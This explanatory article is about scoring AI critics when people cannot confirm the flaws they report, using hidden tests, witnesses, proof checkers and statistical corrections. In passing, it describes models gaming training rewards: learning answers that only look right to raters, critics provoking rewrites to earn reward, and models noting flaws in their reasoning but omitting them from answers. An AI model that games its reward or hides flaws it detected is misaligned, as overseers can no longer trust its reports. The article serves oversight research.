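# Scoring AI critiques with machine-checkable ground truth when people cannot verify the flaw

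## Critiques, and the flaws that people cannot confirm

A critique is a written claim that a piece of work contains a particular flaw. The work can be a program, a proof, a summary or a research paper, and the critic can be a person or an AI model. Developers train models as critics because people increasingly struggle to judge what other models produce. This research is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check alone.

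A critique goes to an overseer, the person or weaker model who decides whether to accept the work. If the overseer can tell true critiques from false ones, a good critic improves that decision. But a critic can also report a flaw that no human reviewer can confirm or rule out. The overseer must then either accept the critique without being able to check it or ignore it, and an experimenter measuring the critic can't learn whether the flaw is real by asking people. Some researchers use a machine to check instead, for example by running the program on chosen inputs or putting the proof through a proof checker.

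### Why ratings fail

Much chatbot training relies on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from a model, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. When raters miss mistakes, this training rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a model could learn in this way to give systematically flawed answers exactly where human judgement is weak. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, extend the worry to research that AI systems write. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, some of which may be unlike human mistakes.

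People miss many flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent and some small tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a defect that the visible checks did not catch, although the instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence barely differed between participants who fixed the defect and those who did not, though the sample was small and most participants called themselves intermediate programmers.

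The case for AI critics depends on an asymmetry that Saunders and colleagues describe: verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The critic searches for flaws, and the overseer only has to check them. OpenAI already works this way on a large scale. Its automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

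### Four classes of flaw

The asymmetry holds for some flaws but not for others, as one short program shows. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's solution converts the path to its full form and then tests whether the text begins with "/safedir".

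If the model had forgotten the test altogether, any competent programmer who read the function would notice. This is a *plain* flaw, meaning one that people find without help.

The real solution has a subtler problem. The function opens "/safedir_backup/salaries.txt" because the path begins with the right letters, even though it lies in a different directory. Many reviewers would miss this, but no programmer who sees that path will dispute the flaw. The flaw is *showable*, meaning that people can confirm it once somebody points it out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from Django, a widely used web framework. The request was to reject any value other than true or false, and an AI agent added a guard that looked right and came with its own test. The guard still accepts the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to True, a flaw that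 people can confirm after one sentence of explanation.

Now suppose that programmers repair the path comparison and build the function into a busy server with a shared cache. A critic claims that a particular ordering of several hundred overlapping requests makes the server return a file from outside the directory. The overseer can't trace that ordering by hand, so they can't confirm the claim or rule it out. A machine can check it by replaying the requests and recording which file the server opens, so this is a *machine-only* flaw.

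A real critique illustrates the last class, *unsettled* flaws. The AI critic that caught the path problem also complained that GPT-4's function opens files only for reading, which ignores uses that need writing. The request asked only for a file object, so no reviewer or test can settle whether read-only access breaks an unwritten requirement. Such cases may be common. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read 110 programs that passed their visible tests and failed hidden ones. Auditor models from three families never flagged 57 of them. For 44 of those 57, two model raters agreed that the specification (the statement of what the program should do) did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. Dong added this rating after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study, so the share is rough. Flaws in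 an argument that people can't follow are also unsettled when no program can check the argument.

Which of these labels fits a flaw depends on the flaw and also on who is looking for it, with what tools and for how long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT dates from June 2024. Trębacz and colleagues write that it shaped their methods but was unsuited to deployment. Its designers needed a way for people to score critiques that they might not be able to verify, so the designers inserted the flaws themselves.

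Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. After each edit, the contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had just caught it in code review. They also tested the bug on an existing AI critic, having been told to write bugs that the critic would miss in at least one of three sampled critiques. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly and replaced the critic twice during the process, but McAleese and colleagues found that the procedure made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for themselves and for the models.

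The same contractor then read four critiques of the altered code side by side, three from models and one "gold" critique made from the contractor's own explanation. On scales from 1 to 7, the contractor rated whether each critique pointed out the known bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, so in the evaluation nobody rated a critique they had written. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to score well on it. They then searched over 28 candidate critiques per program, which let them choose between longer critiques that catch more bugs and shorter ones that make fewer false claims.

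On the planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. By a naive extrapolation, getting the same improvement from a larger model without the special training would have taken about 30 times the pre-training compute. On bugs that contractors had earlier found in ordinary ChatGPT output, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also invented bugs and nitpicked much more than people did. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT draft did so less than the models but more than people working unaided, and other raters preferred their critiques to unaided human ones about 60% of the time.

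McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for planting bugs, even though ChatGPT made enough of its own. On unaltered answers, style influences the ratings. Many of these answers contain no severe problem, which makes them poor training material. Contractors may overlook important issues that the critiques also miss, and they may struggle to validate obscure claims in a critique. A known bug makes rating much easier because the contractor only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Consistent with this, two contractors agreed more often on whether a critique contained the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, at least on the automated version of the evaluation.

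The researchers kept two test collections separate. "Human Inserted Bugs" were planted flaws, and "Human Detected Bugs" were errors that the model had made while trying to get the code right and that an earlier rater had caught and described. People found the detected bugs easier to spot and less severe, while the inserted bugs did not resemble the mistakes that models usually make on their own. This difference matters less for machine-only flaws, because a person had understood and described every bug in both collections. Trębacz and colleagues met the same limit a year later when they tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer raised a new issue, the test could not show whether it was right.

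### What a planted flaw can test

One argument against using planted flaws to study flaws that only machines can confirm is that a person has to understand a flaw to plant and describe it. Someone who understands a flaw in a program can normally show it to another programmer, even one who wouldn't have found it, by naming the line, giving the input and explaining what goes wrong. An experiment with planted flaws can therefore measure whether critics find bugs, but not what overseers do when a critic is right and no person can confirm it.

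The scoring has the same weakness. A contractor can recognise the planted bug in a critique because they have its description, but they must judge any other obscure bug the critique reports without help. Newer benchmarks have stricter rules for matching a critique to the planted flaw, but the problem remains. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare pieces of machine-learning research, one of which contains an injected flaw. The scoring instructions treat the description of that flaw as authoritative, and an exact match requires the same element, change and mechanism. This settles whether a critique found the injected flaw, but whether a different complaint is valid remains a judgement call.

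A defender of planting has a good reply: the planter knows what the flaw is, so the label is correct however hard the flaw is for anyone else to find. Saunders and colleagues provide evidence for this. They asked people to write summaries with a hidden flaw, and later had the same writers judge whether other reviewers had found it. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with model critiques. Even with help, they missed it more than half the time, although the writers knew it was there.

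Guo and colleagues produced a purer example by deleting one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, caught 7%. Both caught all 15 when given a note naming the missing piece.

That jump to 100% shows the limits of the reply. A machine-only flaw stays hard to confirm even after someone points it out, and private knowledge alone can't cause that, because it only makes a flaw hard to find. For example, someone who multiplies two very large primes knows factors of the product that the rest of the world may never work out, but once they disclose the factors, anyone can confirm them with a single multiplication.

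The reply does work when the planter is more skilled than the overseer. A specialist in concurrent programming could plant a fault that a novice can't confirm even with an explanation, and the label would still be right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for a non-expert as stand-ins for future problems that no one will be able to supervise. So the argument against planting doesn't apply to every overseer. It holds for flaws that even the best available expert can't confirm, and for mistakes so unlike human ones that no planter would think of them. OpenAI's developers conceded in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that on an extremely complex task even an expert with a model's help may fail to judge the answer.

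A program could also plant flaws that nobody needs to understand, by altering code at random and keeping the changes that make a test fail. But the label would then come from the test rather than from the planter's knowledge.

### The oracle, and why the overseer must not see its answer

A test in that role is an oracle, a mechanical check of whether a flaw is real that needs no human judgement. Saunders and colleagues wrote some very simple ones. In one of their tasks, a model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and give its correct value, which a short program could check. For the file-opening function, the oracle could be a harness that runs the function on different paths and requests, and records whether it ever opens a file outside "/safedir". Such a check works on both natural and planted flaws, even if nobody understands the cause.

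Many oracles rely on a witness, a concrete object that proves the flaw exists, such as a failing input or a counterexample. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark around witnesses, with people as the final judges. They stress that a verified witness proves the answer wrong, but that an answer may still be wrong if nobody produces one. An oracle also cannot repair a vague specification. In Dong's 44 disputed programs, the hidden tests returned a clear verdict on a question that the task description had left open.

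An experimenter who has an oracle must also keep its answer away from the overseer. If the overseer sees a log in which the server opens a forbidden file, a person can confirm a flaw that otherwise only a machine could, and the experiment then measures whether people can read a log. Guo and colleagues give an idea of the size of the effect, using AI models to review 122 patches. Given well-organised but unchecked evidence, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. When it could see the official test results, it judged all 122 correctly. With the same change, Llama-3.1-8B went from rejecting 70% of the defective patches and 75% of the acceptable ones to rejecting 98% of the defective patches and none of the acceptable ones. Guo and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because reviewers in real use have no official tests to consult. Showing such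 results to the overseer in a study of critiques would spoil the measurement, because an overseer who knows the verdict does not need the critic.

The sound procedure is to let the oracle label the work in secret, give the overseer the work and the critique, and then compare the overseer's decision with the label. McAleese and colleagues tried something close to this in a side experiment. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard competition problems until they had pairs of solutions, one that passed the test suite and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run any code. Critiques did not help them significantly, although the models had beaten the contractors by a wide margin on planted bugs. The researchers suspected an imbalance of effort, because they had drawn many samples to get each pair and only one critique per solution. They also used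 an early critic without the later search step, so the comparison with the planted bugs isn't clean.

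## How a written critique is turned into a score

A test harness for the file-opening function records, for each run, which path the function received and which file it opened. A critique is prose and often makes several complaints in one paragraph. To score it with the harness, an experimenter has to decide exactly what the critic claimed, which run would confirm each claim, and how much credit a confirmed claim earns. Different decisions can give the same critic very different scores.

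### From prose to checkable claims

The experimenter first freezes the work, so that every critic reads the same version and the oracle runs that version too. Dong had one model solve 540 short Python problems twice each, and fixed the test population before any auditor saw it. The population consisted of the 110 programs that failed only the hidden tests, plus 150 drawn at random from the 910 that passed every test. In one of Dong's follow-up experiments, this step failed, and the auditors saw the wrong program for 384 readings. The automated safeguards missed the error because they only checked that the code was identical across conditions, and every condition used the same wrong program.

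The critic then reads the work under instructions that limit the score it can get. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, allowed AI reviewers at most five criticisms per scientific paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. Such a cap may keep out filler, but it also prevents the critic from reporting any flaws it finds beyond the fifth. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, and used a separate score for whether the answer had any flaw. Without the separate score, every perfect answer would have added a false claim to the critic's record.

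A single review can contain both true and false complaints, so the experimenter splits it into individual claims. Kim and colleagues did this by hand for the human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. The human and AI reviews together yielded 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating. The raters first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated significance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant, so an incorrect criticism got no credit for being well documented.

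Each claim then needs a check. Suppose a critic makes four complaints about the file-opening function after programmers have built it into the busy server:

| Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It opens "/safedir_backup/salaries.txt" | Call it with that path | It opens the file, so the claim is true |
| It opens "/safedir/../etc/passwd" | Call it with that path | It refuses, so the claim is false |
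| Some ordering of requests leaks a forbidden file | Replay many orderings | No leak so far, so the claim stays open |
| It should also open files for writing | None, because the request doesn't mention writing | The claim stays open |

Marro and colleagues build these outcomes into their definition of a check. A verifier with a limited budget examines the critic's witness and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved", and it must never uphold an invalid witness. The critic can also claim that the question is ill-posed, for example by giving two incompatible readings of it. If the verifier upholds that claim, the question is dropped from the benchmark and neither side scores. The complaint about writing belongs in that category.

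Marro and colleagues require the critic to supply the witness. Ordinary reviewers rarely supply one, so someone else has to build the check from their comments. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model reads a human reviewer's comment alongside the relevant code and writes a test for the issue. The test must fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the model revises it using the test results. The pass/fail requirement removes tests that never detect the problem and tests that no fix could satisfy. It can't guarantee that the test captures the reviewer's complaint, because one fix may change several things and the test result may depend on any of them.

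After running the oracle, the experimenter has to match its result to the critic's claim. A failed hidden test shows that the program has some flaw, but the critic may have complained about something else. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) uses a strict matching rule to compare AI reviews with concerns that human reviewers raised about the same changes. To count a concern as covered, a judge must quote a continuous passage of the AI review that raises it in the same direction. The wording and the proposed fix may differ, but a neutral description of the code doesn't count. People make this judgement, so the pipeline is no longer fully mechanical.

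### Verdict, reason and repair

An experimenter can score three things in a critique: its verdict on whether the work is flawed, the reason it gives, and its usefulness to someone repairing the work. For example, one critique of the file-opening function correctly calls it flawed but gives a false reason, that it opens "/safedir/../etc/passwd". Another gives a true reason, that the function opens "/safedir_backup/salaries.txt", but a hasty programmer might respond by blocking only that directory. A third explains that the function compares the beginnings of two strings when it should compare directories, which shows a programmer how to repair it properly.

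The verdict is the easiest of the three to score, because the experimenter only has to compare a yes or no with the oracle's label. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for treating every critique with a correct verdict as good, and instead scores critiques by the corrections they lead to. A critic that guesses between two verdicts will often be right, though its written reasons may be worthless.

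Scoring only the verdict overstates some auditors more than others. Dong tested an AI auditor on 25 scientific results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log. The auditor flagged 23, and 21 of its findings about the errors were sound. In one case, it worked out from the code that a quantity reported as 1,000 should be 1. The other two findings rested on wrong calculations. Scoring only the verdicts would have overstated this auditor only slightly, but Dong had to read the findings to know that.

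### One witness proves a flaw, but a failed search does not refute one

The claims about the two named paths specify their input, so a single run can show whether each is true or false. A single leak would also prove the claim that *some* ordering of requests leaks a file, but to refute it, the harness would have to try every possible ordering, and several hundred overlapping requests allow far too many. Exhaustive checking is possible when the problem is small. In one of the tasks that Saunders and colleagues used, a model had to choose values for variables to make a logical formula true, and a critique had to name a clause that the choice left unsatisfied. A program can check every clause, so finding none unsatisfied proves the answer correct.

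The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find a witness than to check it. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

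In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to it. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other substitutions are only slightly longer.

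In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" and explains why brute force was unlikely to find it. The map's formulas have degree seven, so their determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must vanish. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also explains geometrically why the map works, but checking it doesn't require that explanation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day of the announcement and extended the result to every dimension above three by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

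A critic in 2025 who objected that a paper wrongly assumed the conjecture in three dimensions would have been right. But nobody had a witness then, so an experimenter could only have marked the claim unresolved, and one who counted unresolved claims as false would have penalised a correct critique. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, so the same objection about that case would go unresolved today.

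### Precision, recall and the overseer's errors

Precision and recall measure the critic. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic flags. Two other rates measure the overseer's decision about the work. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed items that the overseer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the overseer rejects.

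Dong's figures show how the four measures relate. The main auditor read each program eight times and flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs and 24 of the 150 correct ones. Counted by program rather than by claim, recall was 30% and precision was 58% (33 out of 57). An overseer who rejected only the flagged programs would have had a false acceptance rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 16%.

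The 58% precision depends on the mix of programs in the test. If the test had included all 910 correct programs that Dong's model wrote, the auditor would have flagged about 146 of them at the same 16% rate, and precision would have been 33 out of 179, about 18%. Precision on a test set rich in flaws is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where most of the work may be sound.

Recall is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a critic that flags everything has perfect recall. When Dong pooled readings from three model families, recall rose to 48%, but the share of correct programs flagged rose to 36%. The choice of which findings to count can also reverse a comparison between critics. When only findings that the auditor graded as blocking counted, the main auditor flagged 30% of the defective programs and a stronger model from another company flagged 4%. When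 any finding counted, the main auditor flagged 35% and the stronger model 59%, though the stronger model also flagged more of the correct code.

Scoring also needs a rule for unresolved claims. Dong took 20 flagged programs that had passed the hidden tests and looked for concrete inputs in the auditor's findings. In two cases, an input made the program and the reference solution disagree, so the auditor had caught something the tests missed. In nine cases, the program and the reference solution agreed on every input. The remaining nine findings yielded no valid input. If the unresolved nine were all false, 10% of the flags were right, and if they were all real, 55% were. Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one without saying so.

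### Correcting for an oracle that makes mistakes

Although a valid witness never confirms a false claim, a real oracle can, because a test may contain its own error or the experimenter may have translated the claim badly. An oracle also misses real flaws when it stops searching too soon. If the experimenter knows how often each kind of mistake happens, they can correct the critic's measured precision.

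Let *p* be the true precision, the share of the critic's claims that are real. The oracle confirms a share *s* of the real claims and wrongly confirms a share *f* of the false ones. The confirmed share of all claims, *q*, is the precision that the experimenter observes. It has two parts, the confirmed real claims and the confirmed false ones:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives q − f = p·(s − f), and so:

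p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the oracle confirms 80% of real flaws and 5% of false claims, and it confirms half of what a critic reports. Then the share of the critic's claims that are real is p = (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60, which is higher than the 50% the oracle confirmed. Out of 1,000 claims, 600 are real and the oracle confirms 480 of them. It also confirms 20 of the 400 false ones, for a total of 500. Of the 500 unconfirmed claims, 120 are real, so a failed check doesn't prove that a claim is false.

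Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set with known labels. For an oracle, *s* can be estimated from planted flaws and *f* from claims known to be false. But if the oracle detects planted flaws more easily than natural ones, the estimate of *s* will be too high and the corrected precision too low.

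The correction needs *s* to be larger than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, and it becomes unreliable when the two are close. In the example, an error of three percentage points in *q* shifts the answer by four points, but with *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.20, the same error shifts it by thirty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and adds that reusing the error rates for a new model requires assuming that the judge errs equally often on it.

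That assumption is doubtful for critics. A critic that specialises in request orderings reports flaws that a harness often fails to reproduce. If the oracle confirms only half of that critic's real flaws, an observed precision of 50% means that every claim is real. The experimenter should therefore estimate *s* separately for different kinds of flaw. Both *s* and *q* should also use the same unit of counting, so an *s* measured on whole programs can't be combined with a *q* measured on single claims.

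No correction helps when the oracle confirms nothing and nobody has measured how many flaws it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, reports a batch in which the judge found no problems. Without independent human data, that result set no limit on how many problems the batch actually contained.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

To measure precision, the experimenter checks the claims a critic made. Recall also depends on the flaws the critic missed, so measuring it requires the total number of real flaws, including those nobody has noticed. The experimenter knows this total if the only flaws are planted ones, but usually not if there are natural flaws.

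Two critics can provide an estimate. Suppose the first finds *n*₁ real flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. If the second critic is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one found it, the share of the first critic's flaws that it also finds, m / n₁, should match its share of all flaws, n₂ / N. Solving for the total gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the critics find 60 and 50 flaws and share 30, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they found 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain, and their recalls are about 60% and 50%. Software engineers have used this method, known as capture-recapture, for code inspections. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs only the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found, and these counts can be summed over many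 items.

The weak point of this method is its assumption that the critics find flaws independently. Two critics trained on similar data will tend to notice the same easy flaws and overlook the same hard ones, which makes *m* too large and *N* too small. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the critics again find 60 and 50, but now have 45 in common. The estimate falls to 67. Together the critics have found 65 different flaws, so only two appear to remain when 35 do, and the first critic's recall appears to be 90% instead of 60%.

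Dong's data study can be used to check the formula against a known total. A rule-based validator and an AI auditor examined tables of scientific data, 140 of which contained a planted fault. The validator flagged 92 of these and the auditor 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45. The formula gives about 133, which is 5% too low. These two checkers worked very differently, though, and the estimate may be less accurate with two language models. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in 3%. Similar habits are a likelier explanation for this than AI reviewers finding a larger share of the problems, because one AI reviewer recovered 27% of a human reviewer's points, hardly more than the 26% that another human recovered.

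The estimate will also be far too high if one critic looks only for security holes and the other only for slow code, because they will find almost none of the same flaws. A strict matching rule also raises *N* by lowering *m*. The counts should include only real flaws, because false claims inflate the total.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic with low recall may have detected flaws that it didn't report. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write answers, judge whether an answer has flaws, and write critiques, so that all three skills could draw on the same knowledge. They measured each skill by the quality of the answers it produced or selected.

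The generator score is the average quality of one sampled answer. The discriminator score is the quality of whichever of two sampled answers the model judges less likely to be flawed. The critique score is also the quality of one answer chosen from two, but the choice depends on critiques that the model writes of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is, and the answer with the less damaging critique is chosen. On artificial tasks such as addition, a program checks validity instead. If the discriminator selects better answers than the critiques do, the model's judgement uses information that its critiques leave out.

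The discriminator did better than the critiques on summaries and the logical formulas. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one improved the selection, but it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the oracle check caused this. The critic can make a complaint it has little confidence in, and the oracle discards it if it is wrong, while the discriminator gets no such help. An oracle can therefore hide a gap between detecting flaws and describing them.

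A gap in the discriminator's favour also doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise an author's writing style and associate it with mistakes, and so give an accurate verdict without having any flaw to report.

Newer studies look at the reasoning that models write before they answer. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out flaws in what users give them. On average across five models, 46% of the flaws noted in the reasoning were missing from the final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests how models respond to recommendation requests with faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the reasoning noted the faulty premise but the answer left it out. Scoring only the final answer would count all of these as missed flaws, although an oracle could check the claims in the reasoning.

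*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after researchers inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning, the model sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning them. In those cases, the reasoning contains no claim about the mistake for an oracle to check.

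## Hidden tests and the record of later bug fixes

When a critic reports a bug in a program, an experimenter can check whether the program is faulty by running tests that neither its author nor the critic has seen. The experimenter can also look at the project's history. If the maintainers later fixed the same bug, the critic was right. The history covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, but tests can also expose bugs that nobody has noticed.

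### How hidden tests label a program

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 problems from open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, a model is given a bug report or request and the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it, and the model writes a patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the patch must pass two groups of tests to count as correct. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the patch solves the problem. Those in the second group already pass and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing else.

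An experimenter can use the same test result to score the verdict of a critic that has seen only the request and the patch. Scoring the critic's reasons takes more work, because the tests give only one label for the whole patch.

Even a verdict score can mislead if most tests pass. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, showed Claude 3 Opus a patch and one hidden test at a time, and asked it to predict the result without running anything. It was right 84.8% of the time, against 75.0% for random guesses weighted by how often tests passed. But about 85% of the tests passed, so a critic that always predicted a pass would have done about as well. The model recognised nearly 99% of the passing tests but only about 8% of the failing ones. Treating its unsure predictions on long tests as failures raised the share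 of failing tests it recognised to about 10%.

### Scoring a review by the repair it leads to

To test what a review says and not only its verdict, an experimenter can have somebody act on it. c-CRAB, the benchmark that *Code Review Agent Benchmark* introduces, does this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It uses the tests that its builders made from human reviewers' comments, as follows:

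1. A coding agent (Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model) gets the code and the human comment, but not the test. If its revision fails the test, the builders drop the case, because a later failure might then be the agent's fault and not the review's.
2. The AI reviewer reads the pull request and writes its own review.
3. The same coding agent revises the original code using that review, again without seeing the test.
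4. The test runs on the revised code. If it passes, the reviewer gets credit for having raised the human's concern.

The builders started with 1,313 human comments. They had tests for 481, and 234 survived the first step.

One of these comments concerns a function that checks the layout of a chat keyboard. The human reviewer noted that the input [1] would make the function crash when it should reject the layout. OpenAI's Codex described the same problem, but a standard measure of shared wording gave the two comments a similarity of zero. The repair based on Codex's review passed the test, so Codex got credit.

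The four AI reviewers each passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, and together they passed 97 of the 234, or 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% by construction, since the builders kept only cases that the human comment could solve. Two annotators read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% of them useful. The low scores therefore come mostly from reviewers raising different issues than the human did, which earn no credit in c-CRAB. False complaints also carry no penalty unless they mislead the coding agent. Claude Code, which scored highest, made 7.3 comments per pull request, and Codex, which scored lowest, made 1.8.

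A more serious weakness is that a valid fix can fail the test. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code. The other 192 check its text or interface for the change that the human reviewer wanted. In one case, a programmer had added a database field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. The reviewer asked for a TextField, a type without that limit, because someone might enter three names of 60 characters each and run out of space. Claude Code objected to the same limit and suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. Its review failed because the test checks for the word "TextField".

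The benchmark's builders defend this result by saying that a higher limit only mitigates the problem, while a TextField removes it. That is a fair point, but a repair that removed the limit another way would also fail. The human's reason is also wrong, because Django, which this project uses, applies the limit to each name separately. Even if the limit covered all the names together, three names of 60 characters would fit into 200. Claude Code's reason, that a single name might be longer than 200 characters, is correct. Scoring a review by the repair tests whether its advice leads to the expected change, so a reviewer can pass with a false reason or fail with a true one.

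Three of the four AI reviewers each passed 38% of the tests that run the code and between 16% and 31% of the tests that inspect text. Part of that gap could come from the text tests rejecting alternative fixes, although those tests may also more often cover topics such as documentation, where AI reviewers did badly.

### Training critics on test results

Developers can use the same loop to train a critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method called CTRL. A generator model writes a program for a competition-style problem. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the generator revises its program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

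This reward is noisy, because a good critique may meet a clumsy revision. For each program, the researchers therefore sample a group of critiques and compare each reward with the others:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here *R* is the reward for one critique, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose two critiques out of eight lead to working programs. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get a value of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. Training makes critiques like the two successful ones more likely and critiques like the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, that problem contributes nothing to the critic's training.

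The trained critic works without tests. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the generator solved 7.88% of problems alone, 8.36% after criticising itself, and 11.76% after one round with the trained critic. The last figure equals what the untrained model achieved when it could read the test results before writing its critique. The trained critic's advice turned a correct program into a wrong one on 0.85% of problems, compared with 1.82% for self-criticism.

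But the reward does not measure whether a critique is true. A vague or false complaint also earns it if it makes the generator start again and do better. Xie and colleagues found that programs revised on the trained critic's advice resembled the originals less than self-criticised ones did, and they interpret this as willingness to recommend major changes. The same pattern would also appear if the critic had partly learned to provoke rewrites. Its verdicts give some reason for doubt, because on a scale that combines precision and recall they scored 93 out of 100 for programs that passed the tests and only 45 for programs that failed.

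Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train the critic on the test results themselves. The critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether the program will pass. Training rewards it for predicting the real result, for scoring passing programs above failing ones, and for naming the type of failure, such as a syntax error, a timeout or a faulty import. A coding model trains alongside it and learns partly from the critic's scores, by this formula:

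Ã = A + α·ρ·S

*A* is the value a program earns from the tests, calculated as in CTRL. *S* is the critic's score for the program, put on a similar scale, and *α* is a fixed weight of 0.5. The safeguard is *ρ*, which measures how closely the critic's ranking of eight programs agrees with the test results. It is 1 when the two agree perfectly, so the critic's score counts in full, and 0 when they are unrelated, so only the tests count.

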